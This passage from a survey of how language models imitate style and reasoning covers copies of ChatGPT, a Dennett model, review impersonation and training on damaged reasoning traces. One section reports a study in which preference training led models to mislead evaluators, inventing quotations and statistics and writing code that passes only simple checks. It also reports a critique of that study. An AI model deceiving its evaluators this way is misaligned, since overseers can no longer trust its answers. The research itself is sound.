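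Underwood and colleagues trained one classifier to estimate an answer's date from its language and another to tell real historical prose from a language model's imitation. They used Claude models to judge whether the substance of an answer was right for the setting. In the table, a positive date error means the writing sounds too recent. Higher is better in the other columns. Real passages would average about 90 for writing in a setting.

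| Model | Date error, years | Resemblance to human prose | Writing in a setting | Filling in missing text | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 30.2 | 32.6 | 12.6 | 1.5 | 20.3 |
| talkie, tuned | 12.6 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 6.3 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 11.9 | 44.0 | 65.6 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 2.9 | 88.4 | 53.8 | 38.9 | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.0 | 23.7 | 71.4 | 93.0 | 96.1 |

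When GPT-6 is told to write something from 1884, the classifier usually dates the text to within four years of that. But GPT-6 caricatures old prose by exaggerating whatever makes it different from modern prose. Characters in its nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where the setting doesn't call for it, and the women are implausibly pious.

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 made its prose far more convincing and raised its score for writing in a setting, but lowered its scores for filling in missing text and for knowledge.

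A modern assistant's manner doesn't fully explain the low scores for resemblance to human prose. Talkie's base model scored only 32.6 before any conversational tuning, and tuning hardly changed the score. The classifier is probably also detecting signs of machine-written text in general.

Talkie does much better when it chooses an answer than when it writes one. Underwood and colleagues also measured which of several fixed answers each model assigned the highest probability. Talkie's base model chose correctly for 39.5% of the missing passages, compared with 18.2% for its modern twin. Modern models can do worse than chance here because they may assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern English than to a right one in old English.

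Tuning lowered talkie's score on knowledge and inference questions in this format from 44.0% to 25.1%, although the same tuning had raised its scores on Luo and colleagues' events. Tuning can therefore appear to increase or reduce a model's knowledge, depending on whether the test uses free answers or compares the probabilities of fixed ones.

The caricatures may not come from a lack of information about the period. When Underwood and colleagues showed reasoning models their own weak answers next to real ones, the models picked the real answer 71% to 84% of the time. The models may have learned more about how people wrote then than their own writing shows, though they could also have been recognising human prose of any period.

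## What copying an expert's answers transfers, and why judges overrate it

Developers of vintage models copy a modern assistant's manner while trying to keep out its knowledge, but far more developers have wanted both. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many fine-tuned small open models on its answers, and several reported that the copies came close to the original. Vicuna's developers, for example, said their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

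### Copies of ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned base models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. The workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal or better.

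Training on these conversations left the base model's score about the same or lowered it on each of the standard tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming. Adding more conversations did not improve the scores, but starting from a larger base model did.

Meanwhile, the copies had become very good at imitating ChatGPT's style. The last column of the table compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough ceiling on how closely a copy could match ChatGPT.

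| Resemblance to ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA, untuned | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

One prompt asked how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, another reinforcement learning method. REINFORCE learns from the total reward of each attempt, which varies a good deal by luck. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect and so makes learning steadier. ChatGPT explained this mostly correctly. The copy's answer had the same layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but it wrongly described REINFORCE as using a separate critic for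 each action. Standard REINFORCE has no critic. A reader who knows neither method would find the two answers equally competent.

The crowd workers were often in that position. Gudibande and colleagues also excluded programming prompts because crowd workers could not review them reliably, so the ratings left out a subject on which the copies were weak. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. The comparisons that made LIMA look strong relied on the same kinds of judge.

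### Six thousand short answers

One version of the experiment did raise factual accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions with answers, modelled on Natural Questions, a test of the sort of facts found in Wikipedia. Training on these raised the 7B model's score on the test from 17% to 22% and the 13B model's from 20% to 27%. ChatGPT scored 31%. Training on the general conversations instead lowered the two models' scores to 10% and 15%.

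Gudibande and colleagues conclude that copying one narrow ability is far more feasible than copying ChatGPT as a whole. But part of the difference may come from the form of the answers. Natural Questions gives credit only when an answer matches the reference exactly, so a friendly paragraph that contains the right name can score zero. The 6,000 pairs taught the models to answer in a few words. Those pairs can't have covered many of the facts in the test, so much of the gain probably came from knowledge LLaMA already had. That would fit Gudibande and colleagues' view of fine-tuning, which is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis.

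Within weeks, researchers at Microsoft published a reply, *Orca* (Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues, 2023). They argued that earlier imitation models had learned only the teacher's style because they were trained on bare answers, without the reasoning behind them. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 for detailed, step-by-step explanations and trained a 13B LLaMA model on several million of them. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna and about as high as ChatGPT, but lower than GPT-4.

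Orca's training set was also many times larger than Gudibande and colleagues', so the explanations may not account for all of its improvement. The result doesn't contradict the earlier paper, which had said that an enormous and more varied set of examples might close the gap. Later distillation supports Orca's main point, at least in mathematics and programming, where small models have gained a lot from their teachers' long reasoning traces. There is less support for the claim that students learn the teacher's whole way of working. In the comparison of 14 reasoning models and students described earlier, the students lost the link between a problem's difficulty and the effort they spent on it.

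### A model of one philosopher

A single human expert's writing gives a model very different material to copy than ChatGPT's answers, which cover every subject in much the same manner. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher best known for his work on the mind. They asked Dennett, who was then still alive, ten philosophical questions, and asked the model each question four times. Readers saw the five answers to each question together and tried to pick out Dennett's.

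Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and mistook one of the model's answers for his the rest of the time. Readers of a philosophy blog did nearly as well, at 48%. Expertise clearly helped, since people recruited without regard to philosophical background got an average of 1.20 questions right out of five, where guessing would give 1.

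Eleven experts chose the model's answer to one question, and five chose Dennett's. The question was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have none, because they can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs was still to have a baby. The model answered that some existing robots already had beliefs.

In *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that the experts had good reasons. For most of his career, Dennett held that a thing has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and he explicitly included chess machines. He became sceptical about AI only late in life, in a small part of his work. The model had given something like Dennett's average view across his career. The philosopher Aaron Zimmerman suggested that Dennett had changed his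 mind by thinking further, and that an AI would have to question itself to do the same. Schwitzgebel finds this plausible. If Zimmerman is right, the model had copied many of Dennett's conclusions but not the way he revised them.

Looking back, Schwitzgebel also judges that the model captured Dennett's content better than his style, since its prose lacked his wit. The copies of ChatGPT, by contrast, captured style better than content. Repetition may explain both results. ChatGPT uses the same lists and summaries in answers on every subject, while a given fact may appear once. Dennett restated his main positions across decades of books, but writers don't repeat their jokes that often. GPT-3's pretraining data probably also included Dennett's views.

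### Imitating ordinary writers

Most people leave much less text than Dennett. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested how well six models could imitate 100 Amazon product reviewers, chosen because each wrote in a consistent style. The models were all available in January 2026 and had no extra training. Each model read three of a person's reviews, about 2,100 words, and wrote a new one in that person's style about a different type of product. Half of the prompts gave detailed advice on style and forbade copying.

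Gupta and Ishihara measured the result with a separate program that represents a text's style as a list of numbers. Across the wider collection, the distance averaged 0.20 between two texts by the same reviewer and 0.37 between texts by different reviewers. They counted an imitation as successful if it came within 0.26 of the originals.

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. DeepSeek 3.2 and two versions of GPT-5.2 never succeeded. But Gemini had copied heavily from the examples. Its reviews contained about 700 exact matches with sentences in them under each type of prompt, even the one that forbade copying, while the reviewers' own texts had 58 such matches with each other. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini replaced "fitbit" with "the developers".

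Schwitzgebel's student Bhavya Sharma, who built a replica of him, describes a trade-off that fits this case. A replica perfectly faithful to someone's writing could only quote it, and one with too much novelty would stop resembling the person. Gemini leaned towards quotation, while Claude and the two GPT models leaned towards novelty, with at most 17 exact matches, so they repeated the reviewers' favourite expressions less often than the reviewers did.

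For five of the six models, the easiest reviewers to imitate were those whose own texts were most alike. An unusual style made no consistent difference. This again suggests that models copy the features that recur across a reviewer's texts.

The study tested imitation from a few examples, which a fraudster might try, and its results don't carry over to fine-tuning. In Underwood and colleagues' tests, for instance, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 wrote much more convincing historical prose than the untuned model. The study also didn't ask people to judge the fake reviews. A reader might accept one that is far from the reviewer's usual style because it is fluent and mentions the right sort of detail.

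### Wrong answers that people accept

Readers can see an answer's style immediately, but they need time and knowledge to find its errors. Confidence and detail are also reasonable signs of quality as long as people who know more tend to write with more of both. Preference training can weaken that link, because a model may get higher ratings for confident, detailed answers even when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

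Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training). In one task, a 7B model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to test it.

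For the story questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general votes on chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Training raised evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share of answers that were correct. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

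| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. The trained models had stopped making the mistakes that people look for first. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, but afterwards it argued consistently and invented more convincing quotations and statistics. The wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed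 the evaluator's first test.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report serious problems in the experiment's code. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but during training the model received fewer than 500 tokens of each. By GPT-4o's estimate, that left too little information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model never received the story. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

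Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with general votes, using a newer model, Llama 3.1, that could reason step by step, and showing the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little. They repeated only this one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also found that the programming experiment had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

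Wen and colleagues said the reward model's limited view was part of the design, since human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full story either. Even so, the percentages in the table probably exaggerate what ordinary preference training does. The experiment is still good evidence for a narrower claim, that training can reward only how convincing an answer sounds when neither the model nor its judge can find out which answer is right. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

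### Adjusting votes for length and tone

Public leaderboards face the same problem on a larger scale. On Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength $\beta$ that best accounts for the votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for style:

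$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)$$

Here $z$ measures how the two answers differ in style, and $\gamma$ is the effect of that difference on votes. For length, $z$ starts from the difference in tokens divided by the total:

$$z_{\text{length}} = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

The length term is 0.33 when a 40-token answer is compared with a 20-token one, but only 0.02 when a 520-token answer is compared with a 500-token one. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang made similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. They fitted model strengths and style effects together, so a model whose answers win partly because they are long gets less credit for those wins.

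In the new ranking, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length mattered far more than formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later analysis, estimated a coefficient of 0.238 for length and coefficients between 0.014 and 0.029 for headings, lists and bold text. A coefficient of 0.238 means that one unit of extra length, on the rescaled measure, raises the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%.

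The later analysis also covered emoji and tone, with another language model classifying the tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. Emoji had almost no effect once LMArena took the other features into account. Other leaderboards make similar corrections, and the one described in Scale AI's 2025 *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

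These adjustments can remove too much, because a good explanation of a hard problem is often longer than a bad one, and the formula cannot distinguish padding from the step that made the answer right. In the coach problem, a sentence reminding the reader to count the adults would add both length and substance. The formula also ignores unmeasured aspects of style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that their data are observational and suggest randomised trials in which researchers would deliberately vary length and formatting.

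### Concise answers and the appearance of expertise

Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did vary style deliberately in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, though with a language model in place of human voters. From 127 papers on conversational agents, they collected 12 qualities that developers commonly ask for in a prompt, such as friendly, concise and expert. They had GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B answer the same messages with and without a request for each quality. Qwen3-8B also served as the judge, comparing each pair of answers on all 12 qualities.

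If asking for one quality had no effect on another, the judge would choose each answer about half the time. When the prompt asked for a concise answer, the judge found it more expert than the ordinary one in 25.6% of pairs and more helpful in 23.2%. Asking for an efficient answer had a similar but weaker effect (37.8% and 33.8%). Asking for an expert answer usually made it longer.

Cho and colleagues tried to make Llama 3's answers both concise and expert. When they asked only for conciseness, the judge found the answer more concise than the ordinary one in 81% of pairs and more expert in 28%. When they asked for both, the judge found it more expert in 71% of pairs but more concise in 48%, so the answers were no more concise than ordinary ones. Adding a direction for expertise to the model's activations made the trade-off slightly worse, at 37% for conciseness and 66% for expertise.

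The judge rated only how expert an answer seemed, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. Some of the concise answers may have left out what an expert would include. But model judges can also miss large differences in ability, as GPT-4o did in Raghavendra and colleagues' test on school mathematics. Such a judge might well rate the long, wrong answer to the coach problem as more expert than "148 people. Three coaches seat 144. So 4."

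## Training on reasoning traces whose content is wrong

Judges often mistake the look of expertise for ability, so several groups have measured ability using problems with checkable answers. They damaged one property of the reasoning traces in a training set, trained a student model on the result and counted how many new problems it solved. If the student does as well as one trained on intact traces, the damaged property wasn't necessary for that performance.

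### One trace and seven ways to damage it

Li and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model that was already good at mathematics. They collected 4,618 responses in which a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, correctly solved a hard problem. Each response has a long reasoning trace followed by a short, clean solution. They then made several damaged versions of this set and fine-tuned a new copy of the chat model on each one.

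An invented trace for the coach problem shows what the changes do:

1. There are 140 pupils, and each coach has 48 seats. 140 ÷ 48 is about 2.9, so 3 coaches.
2. Wait, the 8 adults need seats too. That makes 148 people.
3. Three coaches have 3 × 48 = 144 seats, which is 4 too few.
4. So the school needs 4 coaches.

The averages in the table cover four sets of competition problems. The last column shows results for one of those sets, MATH500.

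| Training traces | Effect on the invented trace | Average | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before tuning) | – | 54.2% | 84.8% |
| Correct | None | 66.3% | 89.2% |
| Wrong final answers | Step 2 counts 4 adults, so everyone fits and the answer is 3 | 63.1% | 88.6% |
| 70% of digits random | Step 1 has 162 pupils, 73 seats, and 945 ÷ 41 is about 6.9, so 8 coaches | 62.0% | 85.6% |
| All digits random | Numbers are right only by chance | 2.7% | 5.4% |
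| Words like "wait" removed | Step 2 begins "The 8 adults need seats too" | 63.0% | 86.6% |
| Steps shuffled | The order is 2, 4, 1, 3, so the trace opens with "Wait" | 56.1% | 81.8% |
| Steps deleted | Only the clean solution is left | 49.5% | 79.2% |
| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | Step 2 becomes "Alternatively, let the angle at B be x" | 44.5% | 77.0% |

(The paper's table gives 56.7% as the average before tuning, but the four scores next to it average 54.2%, which is also the figure in the text.)

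Wrong answers and random digits change the content of a trace, and removing "wait" changes its surface style. The last three changes break the procedure. They left the clean solution at the end untouched, but did much more harm than any of the other changes except randomising every digit.

### The look of reasoning without the results

Some of these students sounded like their teacher. After training on shuffled traces, a student began more than 92% of its answers with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", even though it had not yet written anything to reconsider.

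Li and colleagues also trained a student on traces with 67% of the steps deleted. They report that it then used such phrases 45 times as often and wrote nine times as much. Their tables show a rise from almost no phrases to between 20 and 90 per answer, and answers about three to eight times as long. The student's average score was 53.5%, about the same as before training.

The student trained on steps from other problems is a stronger case. Before tuning, it wrote about 700 to 1,300 tokens per answer, depending on the test, and almost never used these phrases. Afterwards it wrote about 5,300 tokens and used roughly 40 of the phrases per answer, while its average score fell by almost 10 points. Each step in its training data was sound, since it came from a correct solution to some problem. But the student would write "Case 2" without a Case 1, or suggest a different approach without having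 tried a first one.

Its answers were also about equally long on all four tests, whereas the student trained on correct traces averaged 3,551 tokens on MATH500 and 13,088 on the much harder 2024 AIME competition. *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* found a similar loss in ordinary distillation with undamaged traces.

So training can teach a model the surface style of reasoning without improving its results, and can even make them worse. The student model may still have had the mathematical knowledge to solve the problems but produced traces that used it poorly.

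### Limits of "structure, not content"

The results for damaged content are less dramatic than the paper's slogan suggests, because a trace that ends in a wrong answer can still contain dozens of correct steps. In the invented example, the student's training trace contains a correct division, a useful reminder about the adults, a correct multiplication and one mistake about the number of adults.

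Even with 70% of the digits randomised, much of the original signal survives. A random digit matches the original one time in ten, so the share of correct digits is

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37$$

When 70% of digits are replaced at random, the right digit still appears in a given place 37% of the time, and each of the nine wrong digits appears 7% of the time. A student that can already work out the right digit minimises the SFT loss by matching these probabilities, so the right digit remains its most likely output. When every digit is random, the student learns to give all ten equal probability. This may be why the average score barely moved at 70% but fell to 2.7% at 100%.

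Milder damage to the content may also have reduced the student's improvement. Correct traces raised its average by 12.1 points, traces with wrong answers by 8.9 (about a quarter less), and traces with 70% random digits by 7.8 (just over a third less).

Some of that difference could be due to chance. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so one answer moves the score by 3.3 points, and the AMC, another competition in the average, has 40. When Li and colleagues removed 20%, 50% and 100% of the words like "wait", the averages were 62.3%, 65.9% and 63.0%. Removing half of the words is unlikely to help a student more than removing a fifth, so gaps of about three points may be due to chance. The contrast between content and procedure is more secure because it also appears on the 500 problems of MATH500. On that test, all three students trained on traces with a broken procedure fell below their starting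 score, while those trained on wrong answers or partly random digits stayed above it.

The student also knew most of the mathematics already. Li and colleagues gave untuned models many attempts at each OlympiadBench problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. With somewhere between 2 and 16 attempts, these models did about as well as the tuned models did with one. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, gained very little from correct traces. Training a small set of extra weights also worked about as well as training all of them, which suggests that the student wasn't learning much new mathematics. Hu, Lu and colleagues, in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, report notable gains in reasoning from fewer than 920 examples.

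The slogan therefore applies to student models with enough knowledge to fill in or ignore bad content. If a student had never learned long division, it would presumably matter a great deal whether the divisions in its traces were right.

### Habits that reinforcement learning can build on

A reasoning habit can also matter for later reinforcement learning. This training makes a model more likely to repeat what it already does in some of its successful attempts, so it can't strengthen a habit the model never shows.

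Gandhi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown puzzles, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. In one puzzle, the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, which can be reached with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but after 250 steps of training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. The researchers proposed that Qwen improved more because it had often checked its results and backtracked before the training began, while Llama had rarely done either.

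To test whether the habits caused the difference, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write several sets of 1,000 worked examples, each showing particular habits and avoiding the others. In each run, they trained Llama on one set with SFT, then applied the same reinforcement learning as before. Llama improved about as much as Qwen when the examples included backtracking. The set with only wrong solutions, mentioned earlier, worked equally well.

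They also tried two kinds of example without any habits, one with an empty trace and one with as many placeholder tokens as the real traces. Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% with both, so writing more before answering didn't help. The empty traces harmed Qwen, which stopped using the habits it had started with.

This result about wrong content means something different from Li and colleagues'. They tested their student models immediately after training them on bad traces. After its training on wrong traces, Llama had a long period of further training in which a checker rewarded right answers, which could have removed any learned errors while keeping the reasoning habits. Failed Countdown traces also contain plenty of correct arithmetic, including correct statements that a candidate misses the target.

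Some good habits are also more useful than others. When Llama's examples showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and working backwards from the target. This may be specific to Countdown, where trying and rejecting combinations works well.

The worked examples were all Countdown puzzles, so they could have taught Llama something about the game as well. Gandhi and colleagues therefore ran another experiment that replaced the examples with web pages about mathematics, selected because they showed the habits. They had a larger Qwen model rewrite the pages as questions, thoughts and answers, then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the result. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama matched Qwen. A control set of the same size, made from pages with few of the habits, led to only limited improvement.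 The same model rewrote both sets in the same format, so the habits are the most likely cause of the difference.

### Traces from a different maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, gave students traces that had nothing to do with the problem. Their problems are mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, and the answer is a path from the start to the goal. The traces come from A*, a standard search algorithm. It gives each cell it reaches a score

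$$f = g + h$$

where $g$ is the number of steps from the start and $h$ is the distance to the goal, counted in rows and columns as if there were no walls. A cell 5 steps from the start, 2 columns and 3 rows from the goal, scores 10. The algorithm repeatedly takes the waiting cell with the lowest score, closes it and adds its free neighbours to the waiting list, until it closes the goal. The trace records each of these operations as a short line.

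Valmeekam and colleagues trained small models from random weights on 500,000 mazes, so the models had no prior knowledge. The researchers trained some on the correct trace and path for each maze, and others on the correct path with the trace of a different maze. They later repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model, on 50,000 mazes with the traces written in English.

The table shows how often each student found a valid path.

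| Student and training mazes | Traces | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, mazes without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| | Correct | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| | Swapped | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| From scratch, randomly placed walls | Correct | 56.2% | 19.9% | 62.1% |
| | Swapped | 89.1% | 29.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, mazes without loops | None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
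| | Correct | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| | Swapped | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

Students trained from scratch did far better with swapped traces than with no traces, and often better than with correct ones. A second run from different random weights gave similar results. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a trace can help without having the meaning a human reader would give it.

However, a swapped trace still contains correct information about grids. It shows which cells are neighbours, how the step count grows and how far each cell is from a goal. A model starting from random weights has to learn all of this from its training data. Writing the trace also gives the model more computation before it outputs a path. Either the information or the extra computation could help, even though the trace describes the wrong maze.

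Consistency also seems to matter. With a smaller training set, accuracy fell when the researchers swapped some of the traces, and rose again as the share swapped approached 100%. This is possibly because a model trained on traces that are always irrelevant can learn to ignore them and read the path from the maze, while one trained on traces that are sometimes relevant can't learn when to rely on them.

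The Qwen3 results look quite different from the others, although the paper describes them as largely consistent. Swapped traces gave Qwen3 no clear advantage over training on answers alone, and lowered its score on open caves by 23 points. Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five kinds of maze tested. On mazes with long corridors, correct traces added 21 points to the score for answers alone, while swapped traces added nothing. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that Qwen3 may have seen maze problems in pretraining. If so, it had less to gain from learning about grids in general, and the remaining benefit came from traces that matched the maze.

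This also helps explain why steps from other problems did so much harm in Li and colleagues' experiment. Like Qwen3, their student model already knew mathematics, so it had little to learn from irrelevant steps. Its training traces also mixed steps from many solutions, while each swapped maze trace was a complete and orderly search.

### Teaching the pattern with a weaker teacher

Lippmann and Yang kept the traces mostly correct but had GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, write them. They first analysed about 17,000 successful traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. These traces typically restate the problem, explore approaches, check results and combine them into a solution, with phrases such as "Wait" or "What if" at the turning points. Lippmann and Yang then described this pattern in a prompt for GPT-4o to follow.

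The two main training sets each had 18,242 traces with correct answers. R1 wrote the traces in one set, and GPT-4o wrote those in the other. A third set kept the GPT-4o traces but replaced each final answer with a similar wrong one, such as 9.11 instead of 9.9. A fourth contained questions and answers without traces. The table shows scores on MATH500.

| Student | Before | Answers only | R1 traces | GPT-4o traces | GPT-4o traces, wrong answers |
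|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.4% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 64.2% | 48.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 52.8% | 56.2% | 78.2% | 77.0% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.8% | 78.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 80.2% |

Most of what Lippmann and Yang call style is procedure, and their prompt asks for both the steps and the phrases. The prompt also raised GPT-4o's own score on MATH500 from 75.4% to 81.2%, so it changed more than the wording. Separating the steps from the phrases would require traces with the same steps and none of the phrases, or the phrases without the steps. Li and colleagues' experiments come closer to that.

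The best evidence that these students already had the necessary knowledge comes from the 2024 AIME. GPT-4o with the special prompt and Qwen2.5 32B before training each solved 5 of the 30 problems (16.7%). After training on GPT-4o's traces, Qwen solved 14 (46.7%). It can't have copied that ability from GPT-4o. The longer and more varied procedure probably let it make better use of mathematics it had already learned.

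The wrong answers did more damage in Lippmann and Yang's experiment than in Li and colleagues'. For students of the same size, they lowered the MATH500 score by 3.2 points in the former and 0.6 in the latter, and Lippmann and Yang's smallest student lost 16 points. Yet, as Lippmann and Yang stress, the only error in their traces is the last line. An answer that contradicts the trace may do more harm than one that follows from a mistake in it, because it teaches the student that its conclusion needn't depend on its reasoning. The two experiments differ in other ways too, including their teachers and training problems, so this is only one possible explanation.

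### Other subjects and unfamiliar styles

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested training on wrong traces, using questions about a text. Each trace has only two steps, which name the type of question and quote the relevant fact, so a program can check both. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, on correct answers preceded by correct or deliberately wrong steps.

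Across three datasets, training on wrong traces did not consistently lower accuracy. In one example, a list of jobs shows that a man worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975, and the question asks who else employed him in 1965, while he was at a university. The Llama student trained on wrong steps misclassified the question and quoted a job from 1959, but still gave the correct answer, the museum.

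These tasks may not need a written trace. Training Qwen3-1.7B on answers alone raised its score on the dataset with the museum question from 6% to 60%. If the model can find the answer directly in the text, it can write the steps without using them, but it can't do this for a multi-step proof.

Bhambri and colleagues also trained two larger models on several kinds of correct traces for the same dataset. Training on DeepSeek R1's long traces gave the best results, even though the people in their study found those traces the hardest to follow.

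Surface style can still affect a student model's performance, particularly if it replaces a style the model already uses well. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Qwen models that got worse and stopped laying out their mathematics in their usual way after training on the outputs of a small Llama model. When the researchers started an answer in Qwen's original style, performance recovered. The training had evidently made the ability harder to elicit without removing it.

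*The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports a related result for small models in three families. Solutions that a stronger model had polished got higher quality ratings but were worse training data than the small models' own solutions. Correcting the logic while keeping the small model's style restored the benefit. Fine-tuning on GSM8K's own solutions similarly hurt Qwen3-4B, as described earlier. Li and colleagues' student model fell from 84.8% to 70.4% on MATH500 after training on short solutions from a public dataset.

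Some developers want to use this sensitivity to keep others from copying their models. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) rewrites a teacher's traces in styles meant to make them poor training data. One style is dense jargon. In another, the teacher commits to a wrong method, states a wrong number, retracts it and then solves the problem correctly. This looks like the backtracking that helped Llama with Countdown, but the teacher makes the mistake on purpose, so the trace doesn't necessarily show how to find a real one.

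### Which property each experiment changed

The experiments look alike because they all involve "wrong" or "imitated" traces, but they changed different things.

| Experiment | Surface style | Procedure | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: wrong answers | Kept | Kept | Partly wrong |
| Li and colleagues: random digits | Kept | Kept in outline | Numbers wrong |
| Li and colleagues: no "wait" | Removed | Kept | Kept |
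| Li and colleagues: shuffled steps | Kept | Broken | Kept within each step |
| Li and colleagues: steps from other problems | Kept | Broken | Unrelated to the problem |
| Gandhi and colleagues: wrong solutions | Kept | Kept | Wrong result |
| Valmeekam and colleagues: swapped mazes | Kept | Orderly, but for another maze | Unrelated to the problem |
| Lippmann and Yang: GPT-4o traces | Imitated | Imitated | Correct |
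| Lippmann and Yang: replaced answers | Imitated | Imitated | Only the answer wrong |
| Bhambri and colleagues: wrong steps | Kept | Kept | Wrong, except the answer |

Removing "wait" was the only change to surface style alone, and the student kept most of its gain. Shuffling the steps, the only change that disrupted the procedure but left each step's content intact, removed nearly all of the gain. For a pretrained student working on mathematics, a sensible order of steps therefore matters much more than phrases like "wait".

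The evidence on content is weaker because the pretrained student models could mostly supply the right content themselves. None of these experiments used false facts to teach an expert's procedure to a student that lacked the expert's facts.

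## What imitation and reinforcement learning each teach about reasoning

The students in most of those experiments learned by copying traces, but some of their teachers, including DeepSeek R1 and QwQ, had learned much of their reasoning through RLVR. The two kinds of training may give models different abilities.

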